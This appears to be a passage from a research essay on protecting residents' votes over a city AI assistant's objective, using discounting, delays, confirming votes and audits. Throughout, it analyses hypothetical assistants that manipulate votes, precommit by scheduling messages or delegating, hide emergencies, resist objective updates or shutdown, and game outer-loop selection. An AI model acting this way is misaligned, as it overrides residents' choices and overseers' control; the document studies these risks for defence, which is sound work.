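where a larger k means more impatience. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out. The table compares an exponential and a hyperbolic agent that treat a 30-day delay almost identically.

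| Delay | Exponential, γ = 0.953 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 62% | 50% |
| 30 days | 24% | 25% |
| 100 days | 0.8% | 9% |
| 1,000 days | practically 0 | 1% |

The difference in the last two rows determines whether any lag can work. If the easier objective brings 1 point a day forever, the exponential agent values everything after day 30 at about 5 points. For the hyperbolic agent, days 30 to 300 are worth about 20 points, days 300 to 3,000 are worth about 23, and each further tenfold stretch adds another 23. This sum has no upper limit, so without a cut-off, no finite lag is long enough to deter the agent from causing a permanent switch. The agent recovers a loss of 5 points by day 55 with a 30-day lag, and by day 1,654 with a 1,000-day lag.

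Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, point out that with an infinite sum an optimal plan may not exist unless the rewards themselves fade over time. They suggest raising the hyperbolic weight to a power β slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite. A long enough lag can then work, but the lag needed may be impractically long. With k = 0.1, the break-even lag for the same agent is about 100 trillion days at β = 1.1 and about 11 days at β = 2.

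Regular votes do more to contain a hyperbolic agent. If each result stays in force for only 100 days and the agent's influence does not carry over to the next vote, the agent can gain only a finite amount from influencing a vote, and a lag of 145 days is enough at k = 0.1.

### Preference reversal and early commitment

Hyperbolic discounting also makes an agent change its mind as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter cite a well-known pattern in people, many of whom prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, they take the $100. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 does the same. At first, it values the $100 at $14.29 and the $110 at $15.28. Thirty days later, it values the $100 at the full amount and the $110, which is still a day away, at $91.67.

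An exponential discounter never reverses in this way, because one extra day multiplies the value by γ whether the day is near or far. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that only exponential discounting has this property if a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is. A person planning in 1956 weighs 1957 against 1958. With a constant discount rate, the two years have the same relative importance when 1957 arrives, so the person sticks to the plan.

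Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent sticks to its plans in every environment only if the weights it gives to future dates keep the same ratios to one another as time passes. This condition holds for an agent that ignores everything after a fixed calendar date, but not for one that always looks 20 days ahead. That is why the assistant with a 20-day cut-off wanted to prevent a survey that it would itself choose to carry out on day 18. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent that looks two steps ahead can collect a reward that grows slightly each time it waits. It always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything.

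The danger is that a hyperbolic agent finds steering a vote more attractive in advance than on voting day. Suppose the city's assistant discounts with k = 1, the result takes effect 30 days after the vote and stays in force for 100 days, and spending voting day campaigning is certain to succeed. The table shows how much the assistant values that campaign at three different times.

| When the assistant considers the campaign | Points lost on voting day | Points gained from ratings | Net gain |
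|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the vote | 0.55 | 4.98 | 4.43 |
| The day before | 3.00 | 5.72 | 2.72 |
| Voting day | 6.00 | 5.81 | −0.19 |

The assistant leaves the vote alone if it decides on voting day, but it campaigns if it can commit itself a day earlier. It might schedule a message to every resident for the following morning, or give the job to another program that it cannot stop. Strotz called this precommitment and observed that people often pay for it, for instance by joining savings schemes with poor returns. An assistant with no way to bind itself would have to choose the best plan among those it will later follow, which Strotz called consistent planning, and it would drop the campaign.

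A test of the assistant's incentives only on voting day would miss this. The designer would have to examine every earlier moment when the assistant could commit itself, and restrict its power to schedule messages or delegate. If the assistant discounted exponentially, moving the decision earlier would multiply the loss and the gain by the same factor, so the net gain would never change sign.

The same problem arises if the city makes an exponential assistant impatient only on voting day. Suppose γ is normally 0.99 and the operator lowers it to 0.9 that day. An assistant that knows this can schedule a campaign the evening before, when a permanent switch to ratings is still worth a net 287 points to it. The problem can also arise when the later decision-maker is a different agent. *Being serious about non-commitment*, a paper on inconsistent discounting in economics, treats a government's successors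 in office as a case of it. Similarly, a patient model could commit a less patient replacement to a plan.

### What language models choose when offered money

The γ in these calculations is a property of training, where it sets how much credit an action receives for later rewards. A trained language model also shows a time preference of its own when somebody asks it to choose between a sooner and a later reward. The two need not match. A model may have learned from books and websites how people talk about saving, and then gone through training that credits each response only with its own immediate reward. (Even training at γ = 0 does not guarantee an agent that never acts for the future.)

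In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a questionnaire that psychologists use with people, with 27 questions that each offer a smaller sum today or a larger one later. If discounting is hyperbolic, the answers imply a discount rate k below 0.005 per day for every model, compared with about 0.013 for ordinary human participants.

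Taken at face value, this is bad news for a lag. At k = 0.005, a reward 180 days away keeps

1/(1 + 0.005 × 180) = 1/1.9 ≈ 53 per cent

of its weight. The human figure would leave 30 per cent, and exponential discounting at γ = 0.953 would leave about 0.02 per cent. If the city's assistant discounted its points as these models discounted dollars, then after a lag of half a year it would need only three days under the ratings objective to recover the 6 points it lost by campaigning.

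But the same researchers got very different answers with a second method. They varied the later sum in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model switched its choice. For two small Qwen models, the average k was between about 0.04 and 0.23, which implies far more impatience than people show. On some questions the model never switched. Asked to explain its reasoning first, the smaller model chose $31 today over $620 in a week and cited its "immediate needs". The larger one, told to answer as a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. The finding that models are more patient than people therefore depends on the standard questionnaire.

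In a further test, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, often with a stated deadline by which the money had to be useful. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The small Qwen model at the centre of the study still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly depending on which option came first in the prompt. Several of the most capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose correctly every time, so not all language models show this kind of inconsistency.

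Other studies also disagree about how patient models are. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that every model it tested discounted money more steeply than people do, the opposite of the 2026 questionnaire result. Prompt wording can also matter a lot. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt told them to care about the future, but adapted only partly to the identity and location of the person they were deciding for.

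More capable models do not make every kind of choice more rationally. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested GPT-4-generation models on classic psychology questions. Larger and newer models made fewer errors about probabilities and forecasts, but on questions about preferences they increasingly gave the same irrational answers as people. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models chose more consistently when they reasoned before answering, and often failed basic tests of rational choice when they did not. Reasoning also made models easier to sway with emotional prompts.

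*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a stable time preference. Its patience test measures how a model trades earlier money for later money. It also checks whether the model's choices are consistent and whether the model can solve a similar problem that has a single right answer. Most recent models did well on both checks, and their measured patience changed little across 36 variations of the prompt. These findings are compatible with the erratic results from small Qwen models, since Fish and colleagues tested many stronger models. The contrast suggests that a designer should test the particular model the city intends to use.

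Even a perfectly consistent answer about money would be weak evidence of how a model treats a vote, because the model receives none of the money and its choice doesn't affect its later score. The answer may only reflect text about interest rates, inflation and prudent saving in its training data. The question also states both rewards and both dates, whereas an assistant talking to residents would have to notice that a warmer phrase today could make points easier to earn next month. Training could reinforce that phrase without the model comparing dates. A model that recommends patience with money may also not plan for its own future score.

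Designers may eventually be able to adjust a model's time preference directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues located parts of the small Qwen model that affect its choices between short-term and long-term options. By adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity there, they raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, and they could also make short-term answers more likely. Stronger changes made the model's writing worse. This method gives some control over what the model says it prefers, but the researchers did not test whether it changes how an agent pursues reward over many days.

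### Thornley's result on patience

Research on shutting down AI systems describes a close parallel to the conflict between protecting the vote and keeping the agent useful. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) considers agents that could prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, or cause them to press it, and concludes that "patience trades off against shutdownability". The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button.

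One of the paper's examples is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be even modestly useful, it should prefer finding no facts at the first step and 101 at the second to finding 50 at the first and none at the second. Suppose people will press the button before the second step unless the agent spends the first step preventing them. The agent can either leave the button alone, find 50 facts and shut down, or interfere and find none at the first step and 101 at the second. If it is indifferent between shutting down after finding 50 facts and running for one more step without finding any more, it will interfere, because it prefers 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first.

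Thornley proves a general version, the Third Theorem. It applies to agents with preferences that are transitive and complete (for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them), and that meet two further conditions. If such an agent is willing to trade some success now for more success later, and would refuse the reverse trade, then in a corresponding case it would give up some success now to prevent or cause a shutdown.

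The theorem is about shutdown and does not cover a vote, which changes how the agent's later actions are scored but lets it keep acting. For a vote, the trade-off still follows directly from the net-gain formula, in which a higher γ always makes a successful campaign worth more. Thornley finds the idea of training agents with a discounted reward promising, though every reduction in patience also makes the agent less useful. According to Thornley, what matters is whether people can ensure that the agent always loses more by manipulating the button than it is willing to give up. A lag helps by reducing how much the agent is willing to give up.

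Thornley expects an agent with no patience to be of little use, because it would ignore everything beyond its next action. MONA's approval reward partly addresses this problem.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such theorems show how hard it would be to shut down a dangerous AI. Thorstad mainly criticizes Thornley's First Theorem, under which an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent the button being pressed. Thorstad argues that an urgent request to shut down should make the agent consider a disaster more likely, and that the request gives it a further reason to comply if it cares about what people want. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

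This reply is less reassuring for a vote. A resident who prefers accuracy to ratings is not warning the assistant of a catastrophe, so the assistant learns little that would make it willing to give up the easier points. An assistant that cared about the residents' free choice would have a reason not to campaign, and might leave the vote alone whatever its γ. But the city's scoring rules do not reward the assistant for caring about that, and discounting the future more steeply would not make it care.

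Thorstad also objects that some proposed solutions impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in return for safety. One of them trains agents not to care how long a run lasts. In a small grid world, such an agent often passes up the chance to extend the run and collect more coins, and the loss grows without limit as the number of coins available in a longer run increases. Steep discounting can also reduce performance. At γ = 0.85, the value needed to deter an agent from pursuing the hundredfold prize, an assistant would refuse to lose 1 point today to gain 10 million points in 100 days.

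## Choosing the length of the delay and the voting rules

Steep discounting makes the assistant less useful, so a city may prefer a patient assistant and a long lag. But a lag long enough to deter a patient assistant also leaves residents living with old decisions. Changing the voting rules can shorten the lag the city needs, though some changes help far more than others.

### Decisions that arrive out of date

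Suppose an agent with γ = 0.999 gains 1 point per step from the easier objective and must give up 5 points to steer a vote, which always works. If the residents vote every 100 steps, the break-even lag is about 2,945 steps. With that lag and one step a day, each result takes effect about eight years after the vote, and about 29 results are pending at any time.

Anyone who moved to the city in the past eight years then uses an assistant whose objective other people chose. Corrections are just as slow. If residents learn that the human checkers favour one political party, they can vote against the accuracy objective in the next vote, but 29 older results will take effect first.

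How much harm this does depends on how quickly opinion changes. Suppose that there are two objectives, and that the majority switches sides between one vote and the next with probability s. The chance that a result still matches the majority's wishes n votes later is

(1 + (1 − 2s)ⁿ)/2.

When s is 5 per cent, the chance is 52 per cent after 2,945 days. The residents would have a 50 per cent chance if they tossed a coin and adopted the winner immediately.

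A lag can therefore do more harm than the steering it prevents. Suppose that campaigning changes the outcome of only one vote in five, which brings the break-even lag down to about 1,337 days. With no lag, the assistant campaigns, and 20 per cent of the time the residents get an objective they would not otherwise have chosen. With the lag, it leaves the vote alone, but 38 per cent of results no longer match the majority when they take effect. If opinion moves more slowly and s is 1 per cent, that figure drops to 12 per cent and the lag is the better choice. (The two kinds of error are not quite alike. Outdated results err in both directions, whereas a campaigning assistant always pushes the same way, and a city may reasonably mind that more.)

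A lag slightly shorter than the break-even lag is a poor compromise. At 2,900 days, the agent that is certain to succeed still gains a net 0.2 points by steering, so the residents wait nearly eight years and get no protection against that method. The lag does deter clumsier methods, which lose the agent more points for the same influence. But a designer who can't accept the full break-even lag should try other measures before settling for half of it.

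### What shortens the lag

The table shows the lag that the same agent needs after various changes to the scheme. The last column gives the chance that a vote's result still matches the majority when it takes effect, assuming the majority has a 5 per cent chance of switching sides every 100 steps.

| Change | Break-even lag | Results pending | Chance of still matching the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
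| None | 2,945 steps | 29 | 52% |
| Vote every 50 steps | 2,277 steps | 45 | 55% |
| Vote every 10 steps | 688 steps | 68 | 74% |
| Double the cost of influence | 2,252 steps | 22 | 55% |
| Make influence ten times as costly | 644 steps | 6 | 75% |
| Raise the cost of influence to 96 points | no lag needed | 0 | 100% |

Shorter terms help, but the residents would have to vote every ten days to get about the same benefit as from a tenfold rise in the cost of influence. Few people would keep that up, and low turnout might leave the assistant fewer people to persuade.

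Raising the cost of influence works better. Each doubling of the cost shortens the break-even lag by 693 steps, and once the cost exceeds the 95.2 points that a whole term is worth to the assistant, the city needs no lag. Since only the ratio of gain to cost matters, the operator can get the same effect by making the objectives more equal in value to the assistant. If the operator rescales the ratings so that they bring the assistant 0.1 extra points a step instead of 1, the break-even lag is again 644 steps. Rescaling requires a good estimate of what the assistant would score under each objective, and the operator must update that estimate as the assistant improves.

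Audits can also raise the agent's expected loss from campaigning. If auditors catch one campaign in ten and deduct 450 points each time, that loss rises from 5 points to 50. A subtle phrase is harder to catch, but it also gains the agent less. With no lag, a warm phrase that loses 0.01 points and raises the chance of a ratings victory by 0.001 gains the agent a net 0.085 points, so the same deduction deters it if auditors catch about one such phrase in 5,300.

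However, the assistant's incentive to choose a neutral phrase over a slanted one depends on how much more often the auditors penalize the slanted one. If they penalize both equally often, the assistant has no reason to prefer the neutral phrase and a strong reason to say nothing about the ballot.

Making influence less effective has the same result as making it require more resources. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide some evidence on how to do this. They had AI systems and people try to change British participants' minds about policy in text conversations. The AI systems wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, and they were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words per reply and made it wait a minute and a half before each, it made about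 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

Even so, the restricted AI did as well as debaters who had practised against the unrestricted one. Capping the length of answers about the ballot would therefore help, but the assistant would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater. The city also could not count on residents to notice misleading answers, because in the same experiments, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

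An emergency override lets officials replace a harmful objective at once, so the city can accept a long lag with less harm from outdated decisions. But for the agent with γ = 0.999, an override that installs the easier objective for 100 steps is worth 95 points. The agent will give up 5 points to encourage an override if doing so raises the chance of one by more than about 5 percentage points. The eight-year lag does nothing to prevent this.

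Brief overrides are much safer. An override that lapses after five steps is worth 4.99 points to the assistant, slightly less than the assistant gives up to get it. The city could also restrict officials to a fixed fallback objective under which the assistant scores no better than under any objective on the ballot. The assistant would then have no reason to provoke an emergency. It might still have a reason to hide one, so officials should not depend on its reports.

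### A second vote before the change

Some constitutions require an amendment to pass twice. According to *Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment* (Albert, 2016), each house of the Italian parliament must debate an amendment twice, at least three months apart, while Denmark, Norway and Sweden require an election between the two decisions. A city could similarly ask its residents to confirm each result before it becomes the AI's objective.

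Suppose that the easier objective never wins unless the agent steers the vote, and that the confirming vote comes 100 steps after the original one. If the persuasion has worn off completely by then, the agent must give up another 5 points. With L now counted from the confirming vote, steering both votes is worthwhile only if

γ¹⁰⁰ × (95.2γᴸ − 5) is greater than 5.

At γ = 0.999, the two sides are equal when L is about 2,201 steps. The total wait from the original vote to the change is then 2,301 steps, compared with 2,945 for a single vote. If the persuasion lasts, the agent gives up 5 points only once, and the total wait must still be 2,945 steps.

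The easier objective may also win the original vote without the agent's help. The agent can then save its effort for the confirming vote, where it faces the same calculation as in a scheme with only one vote. To deter the agent from influencing the confirming vote, the city needs the full delay of 2,945 steps after that vote.

A confirming vote held shortly before the change can create an incentive where none existed. Suppose the city's assistant has γ = 0.99, with a term of 100 days and a lag of 300 days. A campaign raises the chance of a ratings victory from 0.4 to 0.6, and the assistant loses 6 points by running it. With a single vote, the campaign has an expected benefit of 2.5 points, so the assistant does not campaign. If the city adds a confirming vote on day 270 and ratings has won the original vote, a campaign before the confirming vote has an expected benefit of 37.5 points.

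The confirming vote still makes a switch to ratings less likely overall. Ratings has to win twice, which happens 24 per cent of the time with the late campaign, compared with 40 per cent for a single vote in which the assistant doesn't campaign. But once ratings is in force, accuracy has to win twice, and the assistant can block it by swinging either vote. With the same odds, accuracy would win a single vote 60 per cent of the time, but it would win both votes only 36 per cent of the time if the assistant didn't campaign, and 24 per cent if it campaigned before the confirming vote. A confirming vote therefore protects whichever objective is already in force, so a city should introduce one only while the assistant has an objective that residents would want to keep.

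Nevada applies this rule to constitutional amendments proposed by voters, which must pass at two successive general elections. In 2016, 72 per cent of voters backed an initiative to deregulate the electricity market, but in 2018, 67 per cent rejected it, according to KTNV's *Abortion, voter ID to be decided by Nevada voters*. Two other initiatives passed in 2024 and again in November 2026. Support for abortion rights barely moved, from 64 to 63.3 per cent, while support for voter ID fell from 73 to 62.3 per cent, according to early results in Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada voters approve abortion rights and voter ID constitutional amendments*. The 2018 reversal could mean that voters had reconsidered or that a late campaign had swayed them, and a city with a persuasive assistant would need to know which.

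The Scandinavian rule differs from Nevada's because the election can replace some of the people who decide. A city could copy this by choosing a new assembly of residents by lot for each confirming vote. The assistant would then have to persuade new people, even if it had permanently convinced the old assembly. This would hinder it much less if it already talked to everyone in the city every day.

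### How long AI persuasion lasts

Recent experiments suggest that a confirming vote should come months rather than weeks after the original one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on people's political attitudes remained a month after conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, asking 2,782 participants for their opinions again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14 per cent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI had raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers, but about four and a half months later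 neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Over shorter periods, some effects do not seem to fade. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was at least as large after two weeks as on the day of the conversation, although only about 50 people took part. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested a dialogue meant to make people more aware that they might be wrong, and found that its effect on 400 participants was practically the same 14 days later. Both studies concern moral judgment or habits of thought, so the political experiments are probably a better guide to how people would vote on a scoring rule.

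The political experiments are also weak evidence that a small part of the effect lasts. If the effect on attitudes kept fading as fast as it did in the first month after people talked to GPT-4o, only about 1 per cent of it would remain after five months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14 per cent remained after five to ten months, though with different models and participants.

That remainder could decide a close vote. Suppose support for the ratings objective rose and fell by as many points as agreement did in the experiment, which is a rough assumption because the scales differ. If 40 per cent of residents favoured ratings at first, the objective would win the original vote with 53 per cent and lose the confirming vote with 42 per cent. If 49 per cent favoured ratings at first, the objective would win both votes.

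The city's assistant could also renew its influence between the votes, because it talks to residents every day. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world effect of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk with AI. The assistant would lose points each time it campaigned, but almost none for repeating a warm phrase. The confirming vote would be a proper check only if the city kept the assistant from discussing the subject during all the months between the votes.

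### What the assistant does while a result is pending

Even if nobody has steered the vote, the assistant may change its behaviour during the wait because it knows which objective is coming. The mildest problem is that it lets its records go out of date. Checking the schools' admission deadlines loses the assistant one point and then gains it 0.1 points a day, so it skips the check if ratings will replace accuracy as its objective in less than ten days.

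More seriously, the agent may try to reverse the result. As with late appeals, the incentive grows during the wait. For the agent with γ = 0.999, a win for the easier objective is worth 5 points on voting day and 95 just before the change. The agent might gain even more by ending the votes altogether, because keeping the easier objective permanently would be worth up to 1,000 points if every later vote would otherwise have gone the other way.

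An agent may also resist an update because it values its current objective. In the rocks-and-diamonds world of Everitt and colleagues, the user's correction is like a pending vote result because the agent can foresee it and may be able to avoid it.

Two of the agents there judge the future by today's reward function. Everitt and colleagues call the one that avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks "TI-considering", because it takes into account that a new function would change its later actions. The one that accepts the correction and gathers diamonds is "TI-ignoring". (TI stands for time-inconsistency, as when an agent pushes rocks into the goal area and later clears them out again to make room for diamonds.)

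Suppose accuracy is the city's current objective and ratings is the pending one. A TI-considering assistant expects that after the change it will give pleasant but wrong answers, which count as failures under its current objective. It therefore gains if the operator postpones or cancels the update. A TI-ignoring assistant has no such reason to interfere, but it also doesn't prepare for the change. The day before, it might begin a 200-day project that the new objective makes worthless.

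According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between a TI-considering and a TI-ignoring agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the objective from accidents or to let the user change it. A TI-considering agent would try to prevent a faulty update, for example. A city that holds votes so that its residents can change the objective should prefer a TI-ignoring assistant.

The training method may determine whether an agent is TI-considering or TI-ignoring without the designer noticing. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two standard algorithms that learn how much reward to expect from each action. SARSA bases its estimates on what the agent actually does next, and some versions may be naturally TI-considering. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, and may be naturally TI-ignoring.

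A TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to updates only under certain assumptions. One is that the reward function is private, meaning that it has no direct effect on the world outside the agent. A public vote breaks this assumption. If the checkers relax once they know that ratings has won, the assistant earns more points under its present objective, so even a TI-ignoring assistant has a reason to help ratings win.

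A queue of pending results also provides a published schedule of future objectives. The operator could score the assistant's plans by today's version of the schedule and have the assistant plan as if that version would never change. The assistant could then prepare for decisions the residents have already made, with no reason to change those decisions or influence new ones, as long as the privacy assumption held. It would still neglect any work the next objective didn't reward.

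This extends a suggestion by Everitt and colleagues that an agent both learn its objective through an uninfluenceable process and ignore possible changes to that process. They did not consider schedules or votes.

### Delayed effect in human law

Legislatures also delay the effect of their decisions, partly to limit self-interest. Vermeule's example was the rule that a change in congressional pay must wait until after the next election. In *Legislative sunrises*, Fagan and Levmore (2017) argue that "sunrise" laws, which apply only in the distant future, can put decision-makers behind a veil of ignorance. This is the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing one's own position under them. For example, legislators who don't yet know which party will win the next presidential election might agree to create new federal judgeships after it.

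The legal scholar Akhil Amar has raised the possibility of postponing constitutional reforms for much longer, so that the people who adopt them are less able to favour their own descendants. Ned Foley developed this into a proposal for a "Posterity College", according to an abstract on the Election Law Blog. Each state would send as many members as it has in the Electoral College, and two former presidents from different parties would preside. Any reforms the Posterity College proposed would take effect only long after they were adopted.

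In all these cases, the delay works mainly by making the people who decide unsure who will benefit. The city's assistant may not share this uncertainty, because it can expect ratings to still be the easier objective in eight years.

The comparison with law is closer when the assistant is uncertain which objective will be harder. For instance, over eight years it might become so good at finding correct answers that accuracy is no longer the harder objective. The city could also make the assistant's own future uncertain. If an assistant with γ = 0.999 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being replaced each day and gave no weight to its successor's score, it would act as though γ were about 0.998. The break-even lag would then fall from 2,945 days to about 1,448. This would not work if training credited the assistant with its successor's points.

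The comparison is also weaker because a legal delay restrains the people who vote, whereas the assistant doesn't vote and is more like a lobbyist with a permanent interest in the outcome. A long delay might make the residents more impartial, since they can't be sure how the result will affect them. But it doesn't make them harder to persuade, and they may even give less thought to a decision whose effects are years away.

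*Tomorrow's Climate Law, Today* counts it as an advantage of delayed climate laws that businesses would have reason to adapt before the rules bind them. In the city, however, early adaptation is a drawback because it can shorten the effective lag.

Lawmakers can have a rule take effect after a specified event instead of on a set date. Fagan (2016), in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, gives the example of a carbon tax that begins only when average temperatures have risen by 1.2 degrees. A city could do the same with a new objective, but only if the assistant had no influence over the event. If the switch to ratings took effect once complaints had doubled, the assistant would have a reason to provoke complaints.

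The most serious objection to a long delay is that it escapes democratic control. Herz-Roiphe and Grewal (2015), in *Make Me Democratic, But Not Yet*, identify six delayed provisions in the US Constitution and consider at least one a cautionary tale. When one generation makes a law that affects only its successors, the people who must live under it cannot hold its makers to account. Herz-Roiphe and Grewal would therefore reserve long delays for reforms that increase later generations' capacity to govern themselves. By that standard, today's residents could reasonably decide that the city should hold fairer votes in eight years' time. They would have a much weaker case for choosing between accuracy and ratings for future residents, who could make that choice themselves.

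## Testing whether the agent ignores the pending vote

A city that combines a lag with a short horizon relies on the assistant planning only as far ahead as its training settings suggest, but the assistant may plan further. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the experiments that Carlsmith draws on, in which agents trained only on immediate reward sometimes gave up some of that reward to get more later.

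The shift in the title is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like, or by changing them so they are easier to predict. Steering a vote is similar because it changes the standard used to score the assistant's later answers.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the agent's performance. The incentive is revealed if the agent, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the agent behaves that way.

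A horizon shorter than the lag doesn't remove the incentive to campaign, since a ratings victory still brings the city's assistant 4 extra points a day. It is meant to hide that incentive from the assistant. But observers can see only whether the assistant campaigns. An assistant that never does may be indifferent to the extra points, or it may not yet have discovered how to win votes.

Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that an agent would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed. They call these environments unit tests, a software engineering term for checks on small pieces of a program.

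### A game against one's past self

The main test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, the agent's own previous action, which it cannot observe, replaces the other player's move.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
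|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains the agent half a point now and loses it a whole point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent with γ = 0 ignores the later loss and should defect every time, so it passes the test if it defects and fails if it cooperates. Cooperating resembles steering a vote with a lag of one step, because the agent accepts a loss now so that the same behaviour scores higher at the next step.

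Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient algorithm and γ = 0, which means they learned only from their immediate reward, almost always defected. A second setup added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and slightly changes every agent's learning settings. In large populations with short intervals, the agents often cooperated, even though each one still learned only from its immediate reward.

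A prediction task gave the same result. A model had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best guess for each was zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. Plain training produced honest guesses, but population-based training often produced deliberately wrong guesses that reduced later error.

Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without a population. With γ = 0, it went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in 3 of 5 runs, and in 10 of 30 in the full set. Those agents started with one artificial memory of scoring −0.5 for defecting, and their first step followed cooperation. Without that start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often γ = 0 fails to keep an agent short-sighted.

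### Why the short-sighted agents cooperated

Krueger and colleagues identify two causes. One is selection over a longer time scale. Population-based training has an inner loop, in which each agent learns from its own rewards, and an outer loop, which decides which agents survive. If the outer loop compares agents after ten steps, an agent that has been cooperating has a higher score, even though no single act of cooperation increased its immediate reward. To check this, the researchers used a different outer loop that maximized the total reward over a set number of steps. The agents cooperated only when that number was greater than one.

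Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it compared the agents after every step. The other cause is the correlation between past and present actions that Carlsmith describes, which gives an agent that is already cooperating a higher score. Suppose one of five cooperating agents begins to defect. It scores 0.5 while the others score 0, and the outer loop copies it over one of them. At the next step the original defector scores −0.5, because it defected at the previous step, and the outer loop overwrites it, so defection spreads only briefly.

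Q-learning has the same problem. If the agent's previous action were random, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would rightly prefer to defect. But an agent that usually repeats its previous action mostly earns 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects, so cooperating looks better. In the runs that failed, an occasional defection raised the estimated value of defecting, the agent defected for a while, and the estimate fell again. The estimates for both actions stayed around −0.07.

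Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a similar cycle between two Q-learning agents, which cooperated most of the time although neither planned to. The cycle depends on the agent updating its estimate of a rarely used action more slowly than its estimate of a common one. Algorithms that update every estimate at the same speed avoid it, so the choice of algorithm matters as well as the choice of γ. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes a related theorem by Bell and others, which shows that an agent that learns the values of actions may never settle on the best policy when rewards depend on its own policy.

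A lag protects against selection only if the outer loop compares agents before the vote's result takes effect. It may do nothing about correlation. If an assistant has praised the ratings objective every day for a year, today's praise is correlated with an easier objective whether the lag is one day or thirty. A lag would remove that correlation only if the assistant's habits changed faster than the objective did.

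### Moving agents between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. The developer trains several agents, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every agent to a different copy at each step. An agent that cooperates then improves the next agent's score and not its own, so cooperating gives it no advantage in the outer loop.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with plain training. The main exception was a population of ten agents compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning agents cooperated in most steps.

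Context swapping failed in a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers trained 20 recommenders and, every ten steps, copied the most accurate over the least accurate. This selection produced accurate predictions sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. With context swapping, readers' interests changed about as much as before, and recommenders trained without selection learned more slowly. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the groups of readers had diverged, so a recommender suited to one group did not suit the next.

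A developer with assistants in several cities could try the same thing. An assistant that swayed one city's vote would have moved on before the easier objective arrived, and another assistant would collect the points. A lag of 30 days would make this more practical, because the developer could move the assistants once a month instead of once a day. The assistants would also have to stay away from the cities they had left until the developer had chosen between them. But cities differ, as the groups of readers did. And if copies of one model serve every city, swapping achieves nothing, because the model that campaigned also collects the points.

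### The outer loop of a deployed assistant

Choosing which version of a public assistant to release can have the same effect as population-based training on a city, which few developers will use. Carroll and colleagues make this argument about video recommenders that pick whatever should lead to the longest viewing session. Each pick looks short-sighted, but the developer keeps retraining the system on how long sessions actually lasted. Under mild assumptions, the system ends up with the policy that long-horizon training would have found. They conclude that the horizon to worry about is the longest one in the metric. They also warn that the effect may be weaker in practice, because predictions are noisy and audiences change.

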